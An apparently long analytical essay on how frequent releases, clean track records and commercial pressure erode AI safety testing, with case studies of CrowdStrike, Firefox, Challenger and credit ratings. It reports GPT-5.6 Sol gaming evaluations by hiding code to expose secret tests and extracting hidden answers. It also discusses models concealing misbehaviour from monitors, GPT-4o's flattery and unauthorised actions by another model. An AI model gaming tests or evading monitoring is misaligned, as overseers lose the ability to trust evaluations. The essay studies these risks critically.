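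OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its staff saw that something was wrong. That night they changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions.

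### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, also had a lighter process for small updates. Its Falcon sensor monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated the sensor. It tested new code automatically and by hand, tried it on its own computers, and gave it to early adopters before offering it to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out data files, called Rapid Response Content, that told the sensor how to recognise new attacks. It checked these files with a program called the Content Validator, but did not stage their rollout.

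In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule to its sensor. Each rule of this type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the tests missed the mismatch partly because they put a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The first four rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, worked because they also had a wildcard in that field.

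At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules. One required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then it had crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024).

CrowdStrike had relied on the tests from March, the validator, and the success of the earlier rules. But the validator was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, and the earlier rules had never used the faulty code. The company classed the file as configuration data and checked it accordingly, although a bad file could crash the same machines as bad code.

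CrowdStrike had a good reason for the lighter process, because a security company that spends weeks checking each new detection rule leaves its customers open to the attack the rule is meant to stop. A staged rollout would still have limited the damage with little delay, because the fault appeared as soon as a sensor used the new rule. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts, begun testing each new rule individually, and given customers more control over when they install new rules.

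AI companies can also release an update to a few users first, but this works best for faults that are easy to see. Flattery is harder to catch this way because users may like it, as OpenAI's trial users did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Abler models take more work to test

Even if a company released models no more often than before, a thorough test could take longer because the models had become more capable, as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely because the model broke the rules of the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup.

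When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual method, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its tests. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities.

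A better estimate would require more long tasks that are also harder to cheat on, and these are expensive to make. To check whether a task takes a person 71 hours, an evaluator has to pay an expert for almost two working weeks, and may need several experts. The uncertainty comes only partly from models' greater ability. METR noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how much a model cheats, so better instructions might reduce the uncertainty.

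Apollo Research ran short of time to assess Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed "would have taken a significant amount of time" and decided not to give a formal assessment, according to the system card quoted by miclchen. It could have continued the work after the launch, but Anthropic released its next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 12 days later.

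Security tests are also becoming more expensive. Many models now score so highly on routine tests that the results no longer distinguish them. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking", and Cisco built its own test because it had no better way to measure its new security models. Harder tests need software flaws that nobody has published. A test with 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million at the prices Chris Canal of EquiStamp quoted, before anyone ran a model on it. Canal said that one AI company had suggested letting its model search the open internet for new flaws instead. That might be cheaper, but it would mean letting a model with unknown hacking abilities probe real software.

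In the coverage formula, *E* / (*n* × *R*), more frequent releases raise *n*, the number of releases, and more capable models raise *R*, the effort a thorough test requires. If both double, a company needs four times as much testing effort, *E*, to keep coverage the same.

### What happened when Firefox sped up

Researchers have studied how faster releases affect ordinary software, and the best-documented case is the web browser Firefox. In 2011 its maker, Mozilla, went from releasing about one major version a year to one every six weeks, partly to compete with Google Chrome.

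In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (2015), Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues examined 312,502 test runs from 2006 to 2012, covering five major versions before the switch to rapid releases and nine after it. They also interviewed a Mozilla test engineer. Most of the tests were manual. For example, a volunteer might visit two websites and check that the back button worked.

| Firefox testing | Before the change | After the change |
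|---|---|---|
| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
| Test runs for a major version | Mostly 35,000 to 50,000 | Usually under 9,000 |
| Different tests used for a version | Almost 1,100 (Firefox 4) | 270 (Firefox 5), 100 (Firefox 12) |
| Testers across all versions | 6,010 | 105 |
| Operating systems tested for a version | 12 to 17 | Mostly 9 |

Mozilla's testers were busier after releases became more frequent, but each version got fewer test runs and a much narrower range of tests. The engineer said that they had "to cut the fat" and concentrate on the areas most likely to fail. He considered this focus the new system's greatest strength, because the team could examine a few areas in depth. Its weakest point was the loss of volunteers, who had represented the variety of Firefox's users better than a small team could. Mozilla often did not hear about problems until after a release, "in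 effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers". It nearly doubled its team of contract testers to keep up.

Some of these differences may have had other causes, such as competition from other Mozilla projects for the same volunteers. When Mäntylä and colleagues controlled for release cycle length and changes in the project over time, the falls in the daily numbers of testers and of different tests remained statistically significant, but the rise in daily test runs did not. The real reduction was also smaller than the table shows, because the figures leave out some automated checks, such as the tests of different language versions, which Mozilla had moved to another system.

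Less testing per version does not seem to have made Firefox much worse. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions released in 2010 and 2011, before and after Firefox moved to faster releases. It found no significant difference in the number of crashes a day or, after adjusting for the time between versions, in the number of bugs reported after release. But when the newer versions crashed, they did so sooner after the user started the program. Khomh and colleagues could not tell whether weaker testing was the cause or a few serious bugs had happened to get through.

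Faster releases also had benefits. The median time to fix a bug fell from 16 days to 6, and users moved to new versions sooner, which left fewer of them with known security holes. But Mozilla fixed a smaller share of the bugs reported during testing, possibly because its staff could not sort through all the reports. Finished fixes do not always reach users quickly either. *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) concluded that rapid releases "may not be a silver bullet" for delivering fixes to Firefox's users.

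Mozilla argued that small, frequent releases improve quality. This could be true partly because a developer who misses a deadline waits only six weeks for the next one, and so has less reason to rush unfinished work into the current version. The same could hold for AI, because a company that plans to launch another model next month loses less by holding back a doubtful feature than a company that launches once a year.

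The Firefox studies support the claim that frequent releases reduce the checking each one gets, but they give little support to the claim that the product gets worse. They cover one browser, and the 2012 study compared only seven major versions. Firefox also had two advantages that an AI model may lack. Its engineers could usually tell which parts of the program they had changed and test those, whereas a change in training can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended, as it did with GPT-4o. Mozilla could also repair most of the damage from a bad version by sending out a fix. An AI company can withdraw a model, but it cannot undo an attack that someone has already carried out with the model's help.

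## Why does a run of launches without an accident weaken checking?

CrowdStrike trusted its faulty file partly because four earlier rules of the same type had worked. NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle over several years. Hot gas kept damaging the seals in the shuttle's boosters, and officials took each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. On 28 January 1986, after 24 successful flights, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

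### The shuttle's damaged seals

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, did not expect hot gas to touch the rings and included the second as a backup. But in a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote in 1979 that Thiokol's position on the design was "completely unacceptable". Thiokol disagreed, test firings kept succeeding, and NASA kept the design.

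According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the first damage in flight came on the shuttle's second mission.

| Flight | What inspectors found | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one ring | Nobody raised it at the reviews for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Damage to two rings | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test, so they kept flying |
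| January 1985 | Soot behind the first ring in several joints, and heat damage to a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" in substance, and NASA accepted the risk |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying, then waived it for six flights in a row |

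The 1984 calculation left a margin of about 5%. The damage in April 1985 was almost twice the expected maximum and nearly two and a half times a newer prediction of 0.070 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, agreed under questioning that when the damage exceeded that maximum, NASA had decided it could tolerate that too.

NASA blamed the April damage on a leak test done at too low a pressure, so it raised the pressure. But the stronger test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas could reach the rings through those holes. Inspectors had found damage in the joints between booster segments on only one of the first nine flights. After NASA adopted the higher pressure for those joints, inspectors found damage there on more than half of the flights.

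Senior officials heard little of this. In February 1985, Marshall's project managers received an 18-page analysis that named cold weather as a danger. By the time it reached NASA's top-level review, it had been cut to a single chart that did not mention temperature. That December, Thiokol asked NASA to stop tracking the erosion as an open problem, although engineers were still looking for a solution. Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission he had proposed this because he "was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

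The evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. They argued that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. Marshall's managers replied that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring expert, could not quantify his concern. After half an hour of private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The joint was at about 31°F when Challenger took off.

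Data supporting Boisjoly already existed. All four flights at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The managers missed this pattern because they left out the undamaged flights and compared only the damaged ones, which had launched on both cold and warm days.

Allan McDonald, who directed the booster project at Thiokol, told the Commission that contractors normally had to prove their hardware was ready to fly, but this time Thiokol had to prove it was not. Marshall's managers denied reversing the burden of proof. Mulloy maintained that the launch carried "essentially the same risk" as every flight since the first erosion. On that reasoning, the engineers could stop the launch only by showing that this flight differed from earlier ones, and they had no in-flight tests at such low temperatures.

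### More flights and fewer safety staff

NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, after four test flights. The agency flew two missions in 1981 and nine in 1985, planned 15 for 1986, and projected 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that even nine a year had strained the system, and that the faster schedule had left fewer people and less material for each flight. At Kennedy Space Center, some contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more.

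Flights also came too close together for NASA to learn from one before approving the next. The agency held Challenger's readiness review while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters and found more O-ring erosion. They also found serious brake damage, but the manager responsible for the brakes did not hear about it until the day before Challenger's launch.

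Meanwhile, NASA had been cutting back its safety work. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall's safety, reliability and quality staff shrank as the flight rate rose, though it gave no headcount. The chief engineer at headquarters, who had overall responsibility for this work, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. In 1983, NASA also stopped requiring Marshall and the other project offices to report many safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers. The safety director who proposed the change later said the old rules were not productive for the operational phase.

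The Commission inferred that officials had expected "routine" flights to need less safety work, but more flights produced more anomalies to investigate. The cuts may also have had other causes. An inspector complained to the Los Angeles Times (1986) that NASA had only about 90 quality control inspectors and planned to cut the number further. A NASA spokesman attributed the reduced inspections to the arrival of a prime contractor. The newspaper noted that there was no evidence the cuts had caused the accident.

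### Did the managers know they were gambling?

One simple explanation of the accident is that managers knew the seals were dangerous and launched anyway to stay on schedule. Some evidence fits this. During Thiokol's private discussion, a senior manager told the vice president for engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The Commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its recommendation to accommodate a major customer.

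In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Engineers found an anomaly, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded their reasons, and the next flight seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because no disaster has followed. She later found the same process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, as the NASA collection *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* recounts.

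Dunar and Waring (1999), in *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of Marshall, likewise argued that the managers failed to report problems because they sincerely believed the joints were safe, not to hide a danger. NASA had an interest in that conclusion, but the Commission found that neither Thiokol nor Marshall's project managers had thought the erosion risk critical. In an August 1985 briefing, Thiokol advised NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying if the joints met certain conditions.

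Vaughan's account explains more of the five years before the accident, since managers who knew they were gambling would have had little reason to commission so many analyses. It does not fully explain the last six months. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme's managers, but Marshall did not. Several Thiokol engineers also no longer believed the risk was acceptable. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that the failure of a joint between segments could kill the crew. The distinction matters for prevention, because punishing managers who break the rules does little good if the rules themselves let the standard slip.

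William Starbuck and Frances Milliken described a related process in a 1988 paper, *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks*. Engineers build in safety margins because they do not know exactly what a system will face. After repeated success, the unused margin looks like waste, so managers trim it to save time or money. After the next success, the smaller margin seems to have been enough. Trimming can be sensible when people understand the system well. Otherwise, they may not discover the limit until they exceed it.

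The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the Commission's report, described how this happened with the shuttle's main engines. The original rule certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failing. NASA then applied the rule to individual parts. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power. Inspectors had first found cracks after that same running time, so the limit left no safety factor. Finally, officials proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

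Feynman objected in the same way to the claim that the O-rings had a "safety factor of three," which was based on gas having burned only a third of the way to the point of failure. He argued that if a new bridge cracks a third of the way through a beam under its expected load, the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

Checking can stay strict through a run of successes, as it did for the shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested each version the way a critical customer would and treated any error as serious. It had found only about six such errors in the program's history. Feynman saw no sign that standards were slipping, although managers had recently suggested cutting the expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. He advised them to save money by requesting fewer software changes instead, and to keep testing each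 one just as thoroughly. The software team judged its work by errors found in testing, so a safe flight gave it no reason to test less.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose every launch has the same unknown chance *p* of a serious accident, and one launch does not affect another. The chance of *n* launches without an accident is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest accident rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

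*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 clean launches, this 95% upper limit is about 14%. A system that fails at that rate, about once in every seven launches, would have roughly a 5% chance of getting through 20 without an accident.

The calculation does not include anything known beforehand. Someone who starts with an estimate of the risk can update it using Bayes' rule. A convenient starting point is a Beta(1,9) distribution, which has an average of 10% and considerable uncertainty around it. Each launch without an accident adds one to the second number, and the average is the first number divided by the sum of the two. After 40 such launches, the distribution is Beta(1,49) and the average is 1/50, or 2%.

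| Clean launches | 95% upper limit on the accident rate | Average estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5% |
| 20 | 14% | 3.3% |
| 24 | 12% | 2.9% |
| 40 | 7% | 2% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.3% |

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The success of the first 24 flights was little help in deciding between them, because there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed if the engineers were right and an almost 100% chance if the managers were. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to bring the upper limit on the risk down to 1 in 100,000, and flying them would take 12,500 years at 24 flights a year.

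A clean record that lowers the estimate from 10% to 2% is a large improvement, and a company should not ignore it. But the calculation treats all launches as alike, and AI releases often differ in two ways that make the estimate too low.

The next system may be more capable than those in the record. Forty harmless releases of models that could not break into a well-protected network are weak evidence about the risk from one that can. Suppose each old release provides only a tenth as much evidence about the new model as a release of that model itself would. The 40 clean releases then count as four, and the estimated risk of an accident falls only from 10% to 7%. Even if the record applied in full and the risk really was 2%, a fifth of the original estimate, expected harm would still double if an accident were ten times as harmful.

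The company may also have earned its accident-free record under heavier checking than it now plans to do. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, the checks catch nine flaws out of ten, and every flaw that reaches the public causes an accident. The accident rate is then 1% per release, and the company has a 67% chance of getting through 40 releases without an accident. If it cuts its testing so that the checks catch only half the flaws, the rate rises to 5%, and it should expect two accidents in the next 40 releases.

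A manager who counted only accidents would have seen no reason to keep the old checks. The number of flaws the checks had stopped, about three or four in the first 40 releases, would have been a better guide. That number could fall because the models had improved or because the checks had become worse at finding flaws, so the company would also need to test the checks.

### Near-misses and rare targets

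Experiments suggest that people tend to treat a lucky escape as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Every participant read about the same questionable decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, escaped disaster by luck in another, and failed in a third. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

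In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. All received the same estimate of the storm's chance of wrecking the rover, but some also learned that the rover had survived earlier storms unharmed. That group chose to drive more often. The past escapes seem to have made the same probability feel less dangerous.

The effect depends on how people understand the near-miss. In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more careful when the description stressed how close the disaster had come. NASA's evidence in April 1985 could be understood either way, because the first ring had failed completely but the backup had held. Boisjoly focused on the failure, while the officials who waived the launch constraint relied on the remaining margin.

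A long run of clean results can also make checkers less accurate. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on images in which they found nothing.

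Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that many such misses disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer, which suggests that some people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Wolfe's group later found that misses persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. Airports counter the problem by inserting fake images of weapons into screeners' X-rays so that targets turn up more often.

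It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI testing. An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning for days has a quite different task from a volunteer who glances at a picture, and boredom doesn't affect software that scans the same reasoning. The results apply best where people review many mostly harmless records by hand.

### Evidence from AI companies

There is little direct evidence that AI companies have weakened their checks because earlier launches went well. The testers who complained to the Financial Times and Axios said they had less time, but this does not establish that a good safety record was the reason. To show that, researchers would need internal documents like NASA's flight reviews, which the public could examine in such detail only because of the inquiry after the accident.

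Some normal practices at AI companies resemble NASA's reasoning. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with an earlier model it had already assessed as low-risk. NASA let flights proceed when erosion was "within the data base" of earlier flights. Anthropic's comparison had a better basis because it drew on tests of both models, whereas NASA did not understand what caused the erosion. But if two models share a fault, finding that the new one is no worse can make the fault look normal.

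Cheating on tests could become normal in this way. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what a task's secret tests contained, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR reported this as undesirable behaviour. A company would repeat NASA's mistake if it accepted the next model's cheating merely because GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated as often without causing an accident.

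Incidents and near misses can also make people more careful. Participants in the hurricane experiments took more care when they understood how close the disaster had come, and OpenAI tightened its checks after its models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI's response in the months after a public incident does not show how long the extra caution will last.

Clean results are harder to trust for an AI model than for the shuttle's O-rings, because a model may learn to hide its misbehaviour from the people checking it. For this reason, METR warned that a sharp drop in visible faults could be a bad sign. METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. If developers keep training until the visible faults disappear, they might end up with a well-behaved model or with one that evades their monitoring.

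Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be well behaved or badly behaved, and a well-behaved model would pass the tests 95% of the time. If a badly behaved model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is well behaved from 50% to 90%. If a badly behaved model can recognise the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 51%.

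An uneventful launch cannot show how often monitoring would miss a badly behaved model, because the launch looks the same whether the monitoring had nothing to catch or failed to catch something. Deliberate attempts to get past a company's monitoring, like METR's exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, can help estimate this. METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had avoided penalising GPT-5.6 Sol for what it wrote in its reasoning, because such penalties could teach a model to conceal its intentions. Avoiding them makes concealment less likely, but does not measure how often it would succeed.

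## How does commercial dependence shorten or soften the checks?

An AI company earns nothing from a new model until launch. If the model would bring in $200 million a month, another month of testing costs the company about that much in lost sales, plus the testers' pay. The company has to weigh this certain cost against a harm that may never happen, and that seems less likely after each launch without one.

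External evaluators need a developer's permission to test its model before release, which gives them a reason to avoid offending the developer. Customers and governments that have built a model into their work may object to delaying or withdrawing it.

### How long would a company choose to test?

The model below is illustrative. Its numbers are invented, and no AI company has published the figures that would replace them.

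Suppose a company tests for *t* weeks and loses *D* for each week of delay. It believes there is a probability *p* that its AI system has a serious flaw. If the flaw reaches the public, it causes a loss *L*, and the company bears a share *s* of that loss through lawsuits, departing customers and so on. Testing finds flaws at a rate λ, so a flaw has a chance of e^(−λ*t*) of surviving *t* weeks of tests. With λ = 0.5, it has a 61% chance of surviving one week and a 14% chance of surviving four. The company's expected cost is:

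*D* × *t* + *p* × *s* × *L* × e^(−λ*t*)

The first part grows with each week of testing and the second part shrinks. It pays the company to continue until another week would reduce its expected loss by less than *D*. At week *t*, the expected loss is falling at a rate of λ*psL* × e^(−λ*t*) per week. Setting this equal to *D* and solving for *t* gives the best testing time:

*t* = (1/λ) × ln(λ*psL* / *D*)

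If the result is negative, the cheapest choice is not to test. The table starts with a loss of $2 billion, a delay cost of $10 million a week, a 10% chance of a flaw, and a company that bears the whole loss. Each row then keeps the changes from the rows above it and adds one more.

| Change | λ*psL* / *D* | Best testing time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 4.6 weeks |
| Possible loss rises to $20 billion | 100 | 9.2 weeks |
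| Delay cost rises to $50 million a week | 20 | 6.0 weeks |
| Believed chance of a flaw falls to 2% | 4 | 2.8 weeks |
| Company's share of the loss falls to half | 2 | 1.4 weeks |

The possible loss is ten times as large in the last row as in the first, but the company tests for less than a third as long. If the true chance of a flaw is still 10%, the expected harm to everyone after testing has risen from $20 million to $1 billion.

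Higher stakes alone lengthen testing, as the second row shows. Testing gets shorter only if a higher *D* and lower values of *p* and *s* outweigh the rise in *L*. A higher *D* is plausible because the growth in users that raises the stakes also raises revenue. A lower *p* may be justified, and less testing sensible, if the company's models really have become safer, but it is dangerous if the company has only been lucky.

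A larger loss can itself lower *s*. A company that could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt would bear all of a $2 billion loss but only half of a $20 billion one. Above $10 billion, any further loss costs the company nothing, so it adds no financial reason to test for longer. But a company can lose far more than the harm it caused if a scandal drives customers away or leads a government to ban the product. *s* is then above 1, and the company tests for longer than the direct harm would justify.

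Even a company that judged the risk correctly and paid for all the harm would accept more expected harm as delay became more expensive. At the best stopping point, the remaining expected loss is always *D*/λ. That is $20 million in the starting case and $100 million in the third row, even though the third row has more testing, so a longer testing window does not prove that checking has kept up with the stakes. Accepting some of this extra harm may be reasonable, since customers also lose something when a useful product arrives late.

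The best testing time can rise or fall when models are harder to test. If λ halves in the starting case, the best time rises from 4.6 to 6.4 weeks, because the company needs more time to find the same flaws. In the last row, the same change cuts the best time from 1.4 weeks to zero, because each week of testing then removes too little risk to be worth $50 million to the company.

The model leaves out a good deal by assuming that the company can fix any flaw immediately and that every week of delay costs the same. But a company that would lose a large contract by missing a deadline might test freely until then and refuse any further delay.

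Software engineers have used a formula of the same form as the one above for decades. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes the version that Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto developed around 1980. A program is expected to contain *a* faults, and testing finds each one at a rate *b*. Fixing a fault costs *c*₁ before release and a larger amount *c*₂ after. Each week of testing costs *c*₃, which can include the cost of a late release. The best testing time is (1/*b*) × ln(*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁) / *c*₃).

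Goel and Okumoto's formula also sets the best testing time at zero when delay is expensive enough. If repairs after release would be ruinously expensive, the best testing time can exceed the program's useful life, in which case the developer should not release the program. But *c*₂ is the cost of a repair, so the calculation leaves out harm to users unless someone adds it. That omission matters far more for a model that could help someone attack a hospital than for a word processor.

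### How rivals raise the cost of waiting

So far *D* has been a fixed number, but a company with a close competitor may lose more by waiting than one with a long lead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), using a mathematical model of teams racing to build a transformative AI system first. "Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause" (2021) restates the model. Each team's capability determines how fast it would go without safety precautions, and the team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy with anyone's safe victory, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

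Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Safety, *S*, is the chance that the winner avoids a disaster, and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *S*, the runner-up can barely overtake it by choosing *S* − *g*, which is then also the runner-up's expected payoff. If the runner-up stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *S*. It will therefore cut its safety and overtake when *S* − *g* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *S*, which happens when *S* is above *g*/*e*.

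With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the highest its position allows, and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The risk falls to 40% at an enmity of 0.5, and at 0.3 or less the leader can be completely safe. Before the teams know who will lead, each one's expected payoff rises with the winner's safety, so all of them would benefit from an enforceable agreement to be careful. Without one, each gains by cutting its own safety a little.

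The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, and that a single disaster ruins everyone. These assumptions are harsher than the conditions of an ordinary product launch, where a company that releases its next chatbot two weeks after a rival still sells subscriptions and can try again in a few months. The model fits better if company leaders believe that whoever first builds a much more powerful system will keep the lead.

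High stakes can also stop a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how quickly to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide what their systems can do, because neither can be sure that the other has slowed down. The paper itself divides the pressure to race into impatience, the share of a disaster's harm that falls on others, and the contest to be first. The second corresponds to a low *s* in the testing model, and the third to a high *D*.

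Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in a simplified race where unsafe development was faster. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their general willingness to take risks did not fully explain these choices. Company executives have lawyers, boards and reputations to consider, so they may behave differently from people playing a game. But some companies' frontier safety policies also allow for what competitors do.

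### Evaluators who need the company's permission

A developer that dislikes an evaluator can usually launch without it, which is why Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers have to stay on companies' good side. An evaluator that insisted on four more weeks of testing might not get to test the next model.

METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it uses the free access that companies give it for its research and engineering, so a quarrel with a developer could disrupt that work as well as a report. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists up to September 2026, 12 were partnerships with developers, and the other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR sometimes tests a public model without its developer's help, but those tests come after launch.

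METR's note on GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed that OpenAI had the legal power to block some of METR's conclusions. METR had put the same notice of OpenAI's review and approval at the top of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier. METR could still freely publish anything based only on information that had become public. It considered it reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets, and thought informal arrangements were a useful way to try out methods before anyone set up formal oversight.

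Lucas Sato of METR listed some of what had been left out of an earlier report, on GPT-5. The omissions included details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato repeated that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR's openness about OpenAI's veto makes its account more believable, because an evaluator that wanted to please a developer would be unlikely to publicize it. But a veto can influence a report without being used, since evaluators who know which sentences a company might block may soften them, perhaps without noticing. Nobody outside METR can check whether this happened, and METR's own staff may find it hard to tell.

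METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. In May 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR had received private material for the review and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic still partnered with METR on its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that September, and METR had deeper access by October.

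The UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 and, weeks later, did not get access to Mythos 5.1. The timing does not prove that Anthropic was retaliating. Another possible explanation is the American government's request not to share unreleased models with the institute, though OpenAI shared GPT-6 Astra despite that request. Evaluators who suspect they will lose access if they criticise a developer could become cautious, even if their suspicion is wrong.

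### What happened at the credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies are the best-documented case of checkers who came to serve the companies they checked. A bank that wanted to sell a security paid an agency such as Moody's to rate how likely the security was to pay investors back, with triple-A as the highest rating. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged large numbers of risky home loans into securities, then repackaged many of those securities into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs).

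In 2006, Moody's gave a triple-A rating to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities, more than 30 every working day, according to *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* (Angelides, 2010). Angelides chaired the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Of the $869 billion in mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A that year, 83% were later downgraded. Moody's revenue from rating complex products grew by 523% between 1998 and 2007.

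For most of 2007, Eric Kolchinsky ran the Moody's group that rated CDOs backed by subprime loans. In *Statement and Testimony by Eric Kolchinsky Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010), he recalls telling his managers in 2000 that Moody's could not rate a new security backed by telecommunications loans. They praised his work even though it lost them a lucrative deal. By 2007, he says, managers had to justify every deal that Moody's missed. He managed to refuse one questionable CDO while he led the group, but the banker took it to another agency and got the triple-A ratings he wanted.

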